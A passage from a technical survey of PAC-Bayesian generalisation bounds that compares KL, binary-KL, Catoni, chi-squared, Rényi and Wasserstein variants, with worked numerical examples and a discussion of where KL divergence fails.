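where x runs from 0 to infinity. The "−1" in the exponent is there to make the integral converge. With 2n the growing exponential would exactly cancel the shrinking one and leave the integral of a multiple of x. McAllester's version of the calculation gives M = 4n. Because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, Δ_S(Q)² ≤ E_Q[Δ_S²], and so

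Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(4n/δ)) / (2n − 1) )

The published theorem is slightly looser because it has ln n + 2 where this bound has ln 4n. Both give 0.053 for the running example.

This bound has no λ to choose because it uses the squared gap. For a given Δ > 0, the largest value of λΔ − λ²/8n over all λ is 2nΔ², attained at λ = 4nΔ. Using the squared gap therefore has the effect of choosing the best linear function separately for each predictor and each sample. It also adds a ln(4n) term to the numerator, equal to 10.6 in the running example.

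The posterior that minimises McAllester's bound is again a Gibbs posterior, at least when the class of predictors is finite. Its λ solves

λ = 2√( (2n − 1)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) )

which, apart from the logarithm of n and the constants, is the formula for the best λ in the linear bound. Here Q itself depends on λ, and the equation may have several solutions, some of them only local minima. McAllester also shows that a much cruder posterior does nearly as well under mild conditions on the loss and prior: keep the predictors whose empirical risk lies in a well-chosen band of width 1/n, and restrict the prior to those. That is the type of posterior the 1998 theorem covered.

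### The binary KL divergence

The squared gap ignores the size of the risk. Yet a predictor that errs once in a thousand cases has an empirical risk that fluctuates far less than one that errs half the time. The binary KL divergence, the KL divergence between two biased coins, takes this into account:

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The PAC-Bayes bound based on the Donsker-Varadhan inequality goes back to Matthias Seeger and John Langford. In *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2002), Seeger announces a "new and much simplified proof" of McAllester's theorem using convex duality, the relation behind the two variational formulas. His later thesis, *Bayesian Gaussian Process Models*, identifies convex duality as the proof's core technique.

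It is hard to say whether Seeger or McAllester had the inequality first. Seeger's technical report came out in March 2002. McAllester's article reached the journal in December 1999 but was revised in May 2002, and the endnote gives no date for Schapire's suggestion.

With f_S(h) = n·kl(R_S(h), R(h)), step 4 is a surprisingly neat calculation. Suppose that the loss is zero-one, so that the number of errors k on the sample has a binomial distribution. Then e^(f_S) is (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) divided by R(h)^k (1 − R(h))^(n−k), and the denominator is exactly the factor by which the binomial probability depends on R(h). It cancels, leaving

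E_S[e^(f_S(h))] = sum over k from 0 to n of (n choose k)(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k)

which is the same for every predictor whose risk is strictly between 0 and 1. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, uses Stirling's formula to show that this sum is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8, and at least √n for n ≥ 2. Another lemma in the note extends the upper bound to any loss between 0 and 1. The average of a convex function of independent losses can only increase if each loss is replaced by a zero-one variable with the same mean. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) uses the same lemma to state the theorem for real-valued losses.

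Since kl is convex in its two arguments jointly, Jensen's inequality again moves the average over Q inside, and the result is

kl(R_S(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

For p above q, kl(q, p) increases with p, so the inequality gives an upper bound on R(Q). This bound has no closed form, but Seeger notes that it is easy to compute with Newton's method.

Before Maurer's note, the bound had ln(2n) instead of ln(2√n) and divided by n − 1. Maurer calls the improvement "not spectacular" but shows that at n = 10,000, a bound that used to hold with failure probability 1/100 now holds with failure probability below 1/10,000.

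To test whether a better proof could remove the √n altogether, Maurer takes Q to be P reweighted by e^(f_S), the one posterior for which the Donsker-Varadhan inequality is an equality. With that Q, the expectation over samples of exp(E_Q[f_S] − KL(Q‖P)) is at least √n for zero-one losses, so steps 2 to 4 can hardly be tightened. Markov's inequality is the loosest step, and Maurer concludes that a proof without the √n, if one exists, would need a completely different approach.

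Pinsker's inequality, in the form kl(q, p) ≥ 2(q − p)², recovers a bound of McAllester's type with a smaller logarithm:

Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

This gives 0.050 for the running example. It also shows that the exponential moment for the exponent 2nΔ_S² is at most 2√n, even though the tail integral for that exponent diverges. The integral diverges because it applies the tail bound at values of x above 1, which the gap can never reach.

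### Catoni's bound and a general theorem

Catoni keeps λ but wastes nothing in step 4. Let

f_S(h) = nF(R(h)) − λR_S(h), with F(p) = −ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−λ/n)))

The odd-looking F is the function for which E_S[e^(f_S(h))] is exactly 1 under a zero-one loss with independent, identically distributed examples. So M = 1, and no term in n remains beside ln(1/δ). Solving for the risk gives

R(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp(−(λR_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n) ) / (1 − e^(−λ/n))

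Earlier versions of the monograph approximated the exponential moment, but Catoni found that keeping the exact expression was simpler and tighter. For a single fixed predictor with empirical risk 0.2 on 1,000 observations, this method bounds the risk by 0.2402 at 99% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.248.

For fixed λ, the Gibbs posterior still minimises the right-hand side, because that side increases with λR_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P), and λ still has to be fixed in advance. Germain and colleagues prove that the largest value of F(R) − (λ/n)R_S over all λ ≥ 0 is kl(R_S, R) whenever R_S ≤ R. Replacing Catoni's functions with binary KL therefore has the same effect as replacing the linear functions with the squared gap, in that it removes λ but adds a logarithm of n to the bound.

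They also put all these choices into one theorem. For any convex function D of two numbers between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q at once,

D(R_S(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (1/n) · ( KL(Q‖P) + ln( (1/δ) E_S E_P[e^(nD(R_S(h), R(h)))] ) )

McAllester's bound corresponds to D(q, p) = 2(q − p)², Seeger's to the binary KL divergence, and Catoni's to F(p) − (λ/n)q. The proof follows the template in a different order, applying Markov's inequality first, then changing from P to Q, then using Jensen's inequality once for the logarithm and once for D.

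The table shows the largest gap each bound allows in the running example, at three values of the empirical risk. All four rows are valid guarantees if the learner chose λ = 2,000 before seeing the data.

| Bound | R_S(Q) = 0 | R_S(Q) = 0.1 | R_S(Q) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 2,000 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| McAllester, squared gap | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Seeger and Maurer, binary KL | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
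| Catoni, λ = 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.047 |

The four bounds hardly differ when the empirical risk is one half. When the risk is zero, the binary KL bound is about ten times smaller than the linear one, because it then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

In practice, a better prior often matters more than a better f_S. P must be independent of the examples used in the bound, but it may depend on any others. Germain and colleagues built seven candidate priors from half of the training data, then trained the posterior on the other half with δ/7 in place of δ. In their experiments, this algorithm was competitive with the support vector machine and AdaBoost. It was generally much more effective than minimising the same kind of bound on all the data with a prior centred at zero.

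### Changing the data, or dropping the probability

Independence of the examples matters only in step 4. Laviolette notes in *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé* that the binomial calculation fails for dependent data but the general theorem still holds. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from sequences of its own actions and their results, and each state depends on the one before. The paper starts from the linear bound with the exponential moment left unspecified, then bounds that moment with a concentration inequality for Markov chains. The change of measure is the same as for independent examples.

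Step 5 is optional too. Steps 2 to 4 show that the expectation over samples of exp(E_Q[f_S] − KL(Q‖P)) is at most M, and Jensen's inequality then gives, for the linear choice,

E_S[Δ_S(Q)] ≤ E_S[KL(Q‖P)]/λ + λ/(8n)

This bound controls the gap only on average over samples, for one fixed rule that turns samples into posteriors. But the ln(1/δ) term disappears, and λ can be set to its best value because E_S[KL(Q‖P)] is not random. Catoni observes that the ideal prior here would be the average of Q over all samples, which turns E_S[KL(Q‖P)] into the mutual information between the sample and the predictor drawn from Q. Computing that prior requires knowing the data distribution. Catoni also warns against treating such averages as guarantees, because one random quantity can have a smaller mean than another and still exceed it with large probability.

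### What the change of measure supplies

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality holds for every f, so McAllester could use the squared generalisation gap and Catoni could design a function around the exponential moment of a Bernoulli variable. Neither needed any condition on how f_S varies between nearby predictors, or even a distance on the space of predictors.

The inequality is also deterministic. It holds for every sample, so applying it uses none of the failure probability δ, and the learner may choose Q after seeing the sample.

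The prior side of the inequality, ln E_P[e^(f_S)], does not depend on Q. It contains all the randomness the proof has to control, so once Markov's inequality limits it, the bound holds for every posterior. If the prior side changed with Q, step 5 would have to control it for all Q simultaneously, which is the uniform convergence problem again.

Finally, one can bound the prior side one predictor at a time, because it contains an average over P, and one can swap the averages over P and over samples. This swap does not work for a supremum over predictors, which causes a problem when one applies Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality to Δ_S. The duality is also deterministic, but its extra term contains the Lipschitz constant of Δ_S, which is a supremum over pairs of predictors and changes with the sample. Bounding the gap of each predictor separately therefore does not control that constant.

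## From 2014: where KL divergence fails, and replacements of the same family

A bound proved with the Donsker-Varadhan inequality is useful only if its KL term is small compared with n. That term is infinite for a single trained predictor under a continuous prior, and it can be very large for two distributions that are close in parameter space. The running example shows both problems, which grow at very different rates.

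### Two ways to make KL large

If the prior stays at N(0, I) while the width σ of the posterior N(w, σ²I) shrinks, the KL divergence grows like d·ln(1/σ), which is slow when d is 10. At σ = 10⁻¹⁰ the divergence is 226, and the square-root form of Maurer's bound is 0.11, up from 0.050 at σ = 0.01. A posterior that narrow is effectively a single predictor, so the infinite divergence at σ = 0 matters little with ten parameters. With a million parameters, each tenfold narrowing adds 2.3 million to the divergence.

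Now give the prior the same small width, so that P = N(0, σ²I). A learner might do this after centring P on parameters trained on separate data, because a wide prior would make a narrow posterior expensive. The term in d disappears, and what remains is a formula that Beck and colleagues also use:

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²)

With ‖w‖ = 1, the KL divergence is 5,000 at σ = 0.01, and the bound is 0.50. At σ = 0.001, the divergence is 500,000 and the bound is 5, five times the largest possible gap. W1 is exactly 1 in both cases, because the optimal transport plan moves the whole distribution by w. KL also depends on the size of the shift here, but measures it in units of σ.

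When Q has mass where P has none, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and no longer reflects how far apart the two distributions are. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* illustrates this with posteriors in the plane.

### Stochastic gradient descent on a fractal

A posterior can lack a density without being concentrated at a single point. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. At each step, the method picks some training examples at random and adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on those examples.

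The example has one parameter w and two training examples, with losses w²/2 and w²/2 − w. At step size 2/3, each step replaces w with either w/3 or w/3 + 2/3, with equal probability. The long-run distribution of w lies on the middle-third Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle third, then repeatedly removing the middle third of each remaining piece forever. The set has uncountably many points but zero total length, so any prior with a density gives it probability zero, and the KL divergence from the long-run distribution to that prior is infinite.

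Let P be uniform on the interval and draw the starting value of w from P. Each step squeezes the distribution into two copies a third as wide, which raises the density on the surviving pieces by a factor of 3/2. After k steps KL(Q‖P) is therefore k·ln(3/2), which is about 41 after 100 steps. As k grows, KL(Q‖P) tends to infinity, while W1 tends to 1/12.

Camuto and colleagues bound the generalisation gap without a prior. Under regularity conditions and for large n, a predictor drawn from the long-run distribution has, with high probability, a gap at most of order √(D·ln²(n)/n), plus a term for the failure probability. D is the Hausdorff dimension of the distribution, a measure of complexity that need not be a whole number (it is about 0.63 for the Cantor set).

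### One-dimensional thresholds

The previous examples depend on a particular choice of P and Q. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), Livni and Moran found a simple task on which no choice works. The task is to learn a threshold classifier, which labels whole numbers −1 up to some k and +1 above it. Any rule that picks a threshold consistent with the sample has error below 1/4 with 99% confidence from fewer than 50 examples, however large the numbers are.

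Their theorem states that for any learning algorithm, any sample size and any number N, however large, there is a data distribution that some threshold labels without error and that has the following property. For every prior P, with probability at least 1/16, either KL(Q‖P) > N or the expected risk of Q exceeds 1/4. This holds even if the prior depends on the data distribution.

The proof uses Ramsey theory, which shows that any sufficiently large structure contains regular patterns, to obtain a large set of numbers on which the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the examples, and hardly at all on their values. A successful learner has to switch from −1 to +1 somewhere, so its average prediction jumps noticeably at one of the sample points, and moving that point moves the jump. No single prior can be close to all the resulting posteriors when the jump can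 occur in many places, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of places.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) records an objection that some PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter than the one in the paper. The authors replied that Seeger's bound can fail too. The reply is sound, because the limitation proved in the theorem comes from the KL divergence itself, regardless of which bound uses it.

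But the bad distribution in this theorem depends on the algorithm. A learner that knows the input distribution can choose about 1/ε thresholds that approximate all the others and put a uniform prior on them, which keeps the KL divergence near ln(1/ε). The domain also has to be enormous for the theorem to matter, because Livni and Moran show only that the sample size must grow at least like log* of the domain size. Here log* is the number of times one has to take logarithms to get down to 1, which is 5 for the domain of 64-bit numbers.

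With a uniform prior over 2⁶⁴ thresholds, any single threshold has a KL divergence of only 44. If that threshold makes no errors on the sample, the binary KL bound on its risk is 0.63 with 50 examples, which is useless, and 0.005 with 10,000. PAC-Bayes can therefore handle thresholds on any real computer, but it needs many more examples than the task requires.

### Replacing the logarithm

The first replacements for KL addressed a different problem, the need for an exponential moment. Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, trace them to a 2014 paper by Jean Honorio and Tommi Jaakkola that used the chi-squared divergence. Luc Bégin and colleagues followed in 2016 with Rényi divergences. Alquier and Guedj (2016), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, used a wider class, the f-divergences, to get bounds for dependent or heavy-tailed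 ("hostile") data.

Take a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and define

D_φ(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(dQ/dP)]

The choice φ(a) = a ln a gives KL, and φ(a) = (a − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence χ²(Q‖P). The convex conjugate φ*(y) is the largest value of ay − φ(a) over all a ≥ 0, so ay ≤ φ(a) + φ*(y) for every a and y. Put a = dQ/dP and y = g at each point and average under P:

E_Q[g] ≤ D_φ(Q‖P) + E_P[φ*(g)]

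This is the argument that derived Donsker-Varadhan from an inequality between numbers, but with a general φ. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020) work it out for a range of divergences in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*.

### The chi-squared case

For φ(a) = (a − 1)², the maximum of ay − φ(a) over all real a is at a = 1 + y/2, so φ*(y) ≤ y + y²/4. Applying the inequality to g − E_P[g] gives

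E_Q[g] − E_P[g] ≤ χ²(Q‖P) + Var_P(g)/4

Scaling g by the best constant, as in the sub-Gaussian argument, turns this into

E_Q[g] − E_P[g] ≤ √(χ²(Q‖P)·Var_P(g))

The earlier result was σ√(2KL(Q‖P)), which required g to be sub-Gaussian. A finite variance is now enough.

For a PAC-Bayes bound, an uncentred version is more convenient. Since E_P[(dQ/dP)²] = 1 + χ²(Q‖P), the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

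E_Q|g| = E_P[(dQ/dP)|g|] ≤ √((1 + χ²(Q‖P))·E_P[g²])

Let g = Δ_S. For each fixed predictor, the average of Δ_S(h)² over samples is the variance of the loss divided by n, hence at most κ/n if κ bounds the variance. Swapping the averages over P and over samples and applying Markov's inequality, as before, shows that E_P[Δ_S²] ≤ κ/(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. On that event, for all Q at once,

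Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( κ(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) / (nδ) )

Alquier presents this bound as a corollary from the paper with Guedj. If P is uniform over M predictors and Q puts all its mass on one of them, then 1 + χ² = M, and the bound equals the one obtained from Chebyshev's inequality and a union bound.

The posterior that minimises empirical risk plus this bound also has an explicit form. Its density relative to P is proportional to max(0, c − R_S(h)) for some constant c, rather than exponential in the empirical risk as in the Gibbs posterior.

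The proof needs independence only to compute the variance of an average, so it extends to dependent examples whose correlations are under control. It also covers losses with no finite exponential moment. This second advantage is smaller for nonnegative losses, because Donsker-Varadhan also gives an upper bound on their gap from a second moment alone, with ln(1/δ) in place of 1/δ. For these losses, Δ_S(h) cannot exceed R(h), however heavy the loss's upper tail. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, the exponential moment E_S[e^(λΔ_S(h))] is at most exp(λ²v/2n), where v bounds the mean squared loss.

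The price is high. By Jensen's inequality, 1 + χ²(Q‖P) = E_Q[dQ/dP] is at least e^KL(Q‖P), so the sample must be large compared with an exponential of the KL divergence. For the Gaussians of the running example, with prior N(0, I),

1 + χ²(Q‖P) = (σ²(2 − σ²))^(−d/2) · exp(‖w‖²/(2 − σ²))

| σ | KL(Q‖P) | Gap bound from KL | 1 + χ²(Q‖P) | Gap bound from χ², variance only | Gap bound from χ², loss in [0, 1] |
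|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.021 | 2.7 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.024 | 110 | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| 0.01 | 41.6 | 0.050 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁷ | 1,100 |
| 0 (Dirac) | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The variance-only bound also grows faster as δ shrinks. In the first row, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the KL bound from 0.021 to 0.027 and the variance-only bound from 0.037 to 0.82.

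The factor 1/δ comes from using only a variance, not from the chi-squared divergence. Ohnishi and Honorio state a bound for losses between 0 and 1 with ln(1/δ) in its place and only the fourth root of 1 + χ². Their proof has a gap: it applies Hoeffding's inequality to each predictor separately, then averages over P as if all those bounds held on the same event. The result survives with a larger constant. Hoeffding's tail bound gives E_S[exp(nΔ_S(h)²)] ≤ 3, so by Markov's inequality E_P[exp(nΔ_S²)] ≤ 3/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The function (ln u)² is concave for u ≥ e, and Jensen's inequality with u = exp(1 + nΔ_S²) then bounds E_P[Δ_S⁴] by ((1 + ln(3/δ))/n)². Using g = Δ_S² in the Cauchy-Schwarz step gives

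Δ_S(Q) ≤ √( √(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) · (1 + ln(3/δ)) / n )

This is the last column of the table. It is better than the variance-only bound but still loses to KL in every row.

### Rényi divergences

Hölder's inequality extends the Cauchy-Schwarz step to any α > 1:

E_Q|g| ≤ (E_P[(dQ/dP)^α])^(1/α) · (E_P[|g|^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α)

The first factor is exp(((α − 1)/α)·D_α(Q‖P)), where D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α. Bégin and colleagues use this inequality to derive their bounds. At α = 2 it is the chi-squared inequality. For large α, the inequality requires little more than a first moment of g, but it gives more weight to places where Q is much denser than P. As α approaches 1, D_α approaches KL and the inequality requires ever higher moments of g.

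D_α never decreases as α grows, so for α > 1 it is at least as large as KL. Livni and Moran's theorem therefore also applies to these divergences and to chi-squared.

### The inequalities of 2025 and 2026

Recent work sharpens the bounds on the probability of a single event A. Write p = P(A) and q = Q(A). The data-processing inequality implies that reducing each outcome to "A happened" or "A did not happen" cannot increase an f-divergence:

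p·φ(q/p) + (1 − p)·φ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D_φ(Q‖P)

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, use this to bound q in terms of p. They prove that the variational inequality cannot give a better bound with functions that take one value on A and another outside it. They also recover a 2022 result of Antoine Picard-Weibel and Benjamin Guedj, whose version has extra parameters that can be hard to optimise.

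The new bounds are tighter than known ones for several divergences, including squared Hellinger and reverse KL, and match them for KL and chi-squared. The KL bound is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality applied to a function that equals a constant on the set A and zero elsewhere.

One inequality is new. For any γ ≥ 1,

q ≤ γp + E_P[(dQ/dP − γ)₊]

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. An older lemma has the probability under Q that dQ/dP exceeds γ as its last term, and so ignores by how much. Let P be uniform over 1,000 predictors and Q uniform over 100 of them, so that dQ/dP is 10 on those. With γ = 5, the last term is 1 in the old lemma and 0.5 in the new inequality.

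Liu and colleagues also derive a PAC-Bayes bound in which the divergence enters through its logarithm. For a loss between 0 and 1 and the chi-squared divergence, it is

Δ_S(Q) ≤ √(1/2n) · ( ln(√(1 + χ²(Q‖P))/δ) + 2.11 )

At σ = 0.01 this gives 0.19, far below 1,100, though KL gives a still lower 0.050. It requires a sub-Gaussian loss, so it loses the advantage of chi-squared, which needs only a weak moment condition. Muhan Guan and colleagues had already used data processing for PAC-Bayes bounds in 2025, but only for losses between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues describe their own bounds as usually tighter, but leave open how tight they are for practical algorithms.

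### Why absolute continuity keeps coming back

These replacements don't help with a Dirac posterior. Beck and colleagues object that Rényi and f-divergences in general still require absolute continuity. For most of them, the reason is the same as for KL. An inequality that holds for every function g must hold even when g is arbitrarily large where only Q has mass, so its divergence term must be infinite.

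The way out is to allow fewer functions. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any event, is the f-divergence with φ(a) = |a − 1|/2. Its conjugate is infinite for y > 1/2, so the inequality is informative only for functions of limited range. After a shift, it says that for g between 0 and 1,

E_Q[g] ≤ E_P[g] + TV(Q, P)

Total variation never exceeds 1, with or without absolute continuity. But it equals 1 for every Dirac posterior under a continuous prior, which makes the inequality trivial. It is also practically 1 for the two narrow Gaussians at σ = 0.01, and would still be if they were a thousand times further apart. The total-variation term does not shrink with n unless something else limits the range of Δ_S, and the total-variation PAC-Bayes bounds of 2022 use it with such a limit.

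Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality restricts the slope of g instead of its range. A Lipschitz function can change between two points by at most a constant times the distance between them, so its values where P has mass limit its values where P has none.

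## 2017 to 2022: Wasserstein bounds on the average generalisation gap

In 1999 Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich Götze proved a theorem that connects Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality with the Donsker-Varadhan inequality and shows for which priors the KL divergence controls W1.

### The Bobkov-Götze theorem

Let P be a distribution whose average distance from some fixed point is finite, and let σ be a positive number. The inequality

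W1(Q, P) ≤ √(2σ²·KL(Q‖P))

holds for every Q if and only if every function with Lipschitz constant 1 is sub-Gaussian under P with parameter σ. The proof in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) needs only Donsker-Varadhan and duality.

Suppose first that the sub-Gaussian condition holds, so every f with Lipschitz constant 1 is sub-Gaussian with the same σ. For each such f, Donsker-Varadhan with the best λ gives E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ≤ σ√(2KL(Q‖P)). By duality, the largest of these differences is W1(Q, P), so W1(Q, P) ≤ σ√(2KL(Q‖P)).

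For the converse, suppose that the inequality holds for every Q, and take an f with Lipschitz constant 1 and E_P[f] = 0. For any λ > 0,

E_Q[f] ≤ W1(Q, P) ≤ √(2σ²·KL(Q‖P)) ≤ KL(Q‖P)/λ + λσ²/2

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives λE_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every Q. By the second variational formula, the largest value of the left-hand side over all Q is ln E_P[e^(λf)], so f satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition for positive λ. The same argument applied to −f proves the condition for negative λ.

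The standard Gaussian satisfies the inequality with σ = 1 in any number of dimensions. This follows from a stronger result, W2(Q, P)² ≤ 2KL(Q‖P), which Michel Talagrand proved in 1996. *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* (Gozlan and Léonard, 2010) gives a short proof in one dimension. In the running example, the theorem bounds W1 by √(2 × 41.6) ≈ 9.1, about three times its true value. For P = N(0, σ²I) the parameter is σ, and if Q = N(w, σ²I), both sides equal ‖w‖ because the factor 2σ² offsets the growth of the KL divergence as σ shrinks.

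A prior supported on a set of diameter D also satisfies the condition, with σ = D/2, because a 1-Lipschitz function then varies by at most D and Hoeffding's lemma applies. If every two distinct points are at distance 1, W1 is the total variation distance and the theorem gives Pinsker's inequality. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian don't satisfy the condition. *Convergence rate and concentration inequalities for Gibbs sampling in high dimension* (2014) mentions an equivalent condition, Gaussian integrability, which requires the expectation of exp(a‖h‖²) under P to be finite for some a > 0. For the Laplace distribution, with density proportional to e^(−|h|), this expectation is infinite for every a > 0.

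Katalin Marton had shown in 1986 that such inequalities imply that Lipschitz functions stay close to their typical values. According to Gozlan and Léonard, analysts and probabilists did not notice the result for ten years. Katselis (2021) notes in *On Concentration Inequalities for Vector-Valued Lipschitz Functions* that Bobkov and Götze extended Marton's argument into an equivalence.

If the prior satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition, a bound of the form Δ_S(Q) ≤ c·W1(Q, P) implies Δ_S(Q) ≤ cσ√(2KL(Q‖P)). A KL bound does not imply a Wasserstein bound in the same way, because KL(Q‖P) can be infinite while W1(Q, P) is arbitrarily small. The derived KL bound is as good as the usual √(KL(Q‖P)/2n) only if c is at most 1/(2σ√n), which is 0.005 for the prior of the running example. Applying duality directly to the loss gives c = L = 1, which is too large.

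### Mutual information

The Wasserstein bounds published before 2022 concern the generalisation gap averaged over samples, E_S[Δ_S(Q_S)]. Here Q_S is the posterior that the learning algorithm produces from the sample S, and the algorithm draws its output h from Q_S. Let Q̄ be the average of Q_S over all samples, which is the marginal distribution of h.

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) applies Donsker-Varadhan to two distributions of pairs (S, h): the joint law, where h comes from Q_S, and the product law, where h comes from Q̄ independently of S. The KL divergence between the two laws is the mutual information I.

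Suppose that the loss of each fixed predictor is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ when the example is random. Under the product law, Δ_S(h) is then for each h an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√n. Donsker-Varadhan for λΔ_S(h), with the best λ, gives

|E_S[Δ_S(Q_S)]| ≤ √(2σ²I/n)

(Xu and Raginsky apply the inequality to the empirical risk instead of the gap. The empirical risk need not have parameter σ/√n under the product law, because the expected risk differs between predictors. Using the gap repairs the proof.)

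For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is √(I/(2n)), which also follows from Catoni's average bound with prior Q̄ and the optimal λ. Xu and Raginsky extended a result of Daniel Russo and James Zou from finitely many predictors to arbitrary classes. I is at most ln k if the output is always one of k predictors, and 0 if the algorithm ignores the sample. But when an algorithm computes real-valued parameters from continuous data without adding noise, I is typically infinite, for the same reason that a Dirac posterior has infinite KL divergence.

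### Duality in place of Donsker-Varadhan

A Wasserstein bound avoids this problem. Averaged over samples, the expected risk of the output is E_Q̄[R]. Because Q̄ does not depend on the sample, this equals E_S[E_Q̄[R_S]]. Hence

E_S[Δ_S(Q_S)] = E_S[ E_Q̄[R_S] − E_{Q_S}[R_S] ] ≤ L·E_S[W1(Q_S, Q̄)]

The last step applies duality to the empirical risk, which is L-Lipschitz in the predictor if the loss is L-Lipschitz for every example. Hao Wang and colleagues published this bound in 2019. A year earlier, Lopez and Jog had used the distance between the distribution of the sample and its conditional distribution given the output. Their bound requires the loss to be Lipschitz in the example instead of the predictor.

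Wang's bound has no factor 1/√n, so it shrinks only if Q_S gets closer to its average Q̄ as the sample grows. Suppose every example contains a fair random bit, and the algorithm chooses between two predictors at distance 1 according to whether the sum of the n bits is even or odd. Q_S is always a Dirac distribution at one predictor, and Q̄ gives each predictor probability one half, so the bound is L/2 for every n. The mutual information between the sample and the output is ln 2, so for a loss between 0 and 1 and n = 10,000, Xu and Raginsky's bound is 0.006. The true average gap is zero, because the choice of predictor is independent of any single example.

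### One example at a time

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance*, apply duality to one example at a time. Let Z_i be the i-th example, and let Q_i be the distribution of the output for someone who knows only Z_i. If h′ is a draw from Q̄ independent of the sample, then

E_S[Δ_S(Q_S)] = (1/n) · sum over i of E[ℓ(h′, Z_i) − ℓ(h, Z_i)]

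since the average of ℓ(h′, Z_i) is again the expected risk of the output. Once Z_i is fixed, h has distribution Q_i, and duality for the function ℓ(·, Z_i) gives

|E_S[Δ_S(Q_S)]| ≤ (L/n) · sum over i of E[W1(Q_i, Q̄)]

The factor 1/n only turns the sum into an average, so any rate in n has to come from the distances. These are small if one example among n barely changes the distribution of the output. On average they are never larger than the whole-sample distance, because Q_i is an average of posteriors Q_S and W1 is convex. In the even-or-odd example they are zero for n ≥ 2.

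The distance W1(Q_i, Q̄) can shrink as n grows. If redrawing Z_i while keeping the other examples fixed moves the output by at most c/n, then W1(Q_i, Q̄) is at most c/n, because the old and new outputs form a coupling of Q_i and Q̄. Many algorithms are stable in this sense. Li and He use a related kind of stability to justify the sub-Gaussian assumption in their bound for knowledge distillation.

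Mutual information gives a rate in n without assuming stability. Because the examples are independent, the information that the output carries about each one sums to at most I, so the average is at most I/n. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that when losses lie between 0 and 1 and any two different predictors are at distance 1, the single-example bound is at most √(I/(2n)), which is Xu and Raginsky's bound. The Bobkov-Götze theorem extends the argument to ordinary distances. If every function with Lipschitz constant 1 is sub-Gaussian under Q̄ with parameter τ, the single-example bound is at most Lτ√(2I/n).

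The worked example estimates a mean. The data points z come from a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and covariance I, the output h is the sample average, and the loss is the distance ‖h − z‖, which has Lipschitz constant 1. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the values are as follows.

| Quantity | Value | Order in n |
|---|---|---|
| True average gap | 0.00031 | 1/n |
| Wasserstein bound, one example at a time | 0.00031 | 1/n |
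| Mutual-information bound, one example at a time | 0.032 | 1/√n |
| Wasserstein bound, whole sample | 0.044 | 1/√n |
| Mutual-information bound, whole sample | infinite | none |

The third row uses a bound that Yuheng Bu and colleagues published in 2020, which replaces I/n with the information about a single example. The loss ‖h − z‖ has Lipschitz constant 1 in z, so by the Gaussian case of the Bobkov-Götze theorem it is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1 for every h. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues consider the bound inapplicable for d > 1 on the mistaken ground that the loss is not sub-Gaussian.

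Learning one example z shifts the distribution of the sample average by ‖z − μ‖/n, and W1 almost equals that shift. KL divergence measures the shift relative to the width of Q̄, which is 1/√n, and is about ‖z − μ‖²/2n. Its square root is of order 1/√n, so the information bound is looser by a factor of about 100 here.

Zhang, Liu and Tao had already obtained a single-example bound for algorithms that ignore the order of the examples in *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018). *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures* (2022) tightens the general version by averaging the distributions Q_i over i, for a given value of the example, before measuring the distance to Q̄. The bound stays the same for algorithms that ignore the order.

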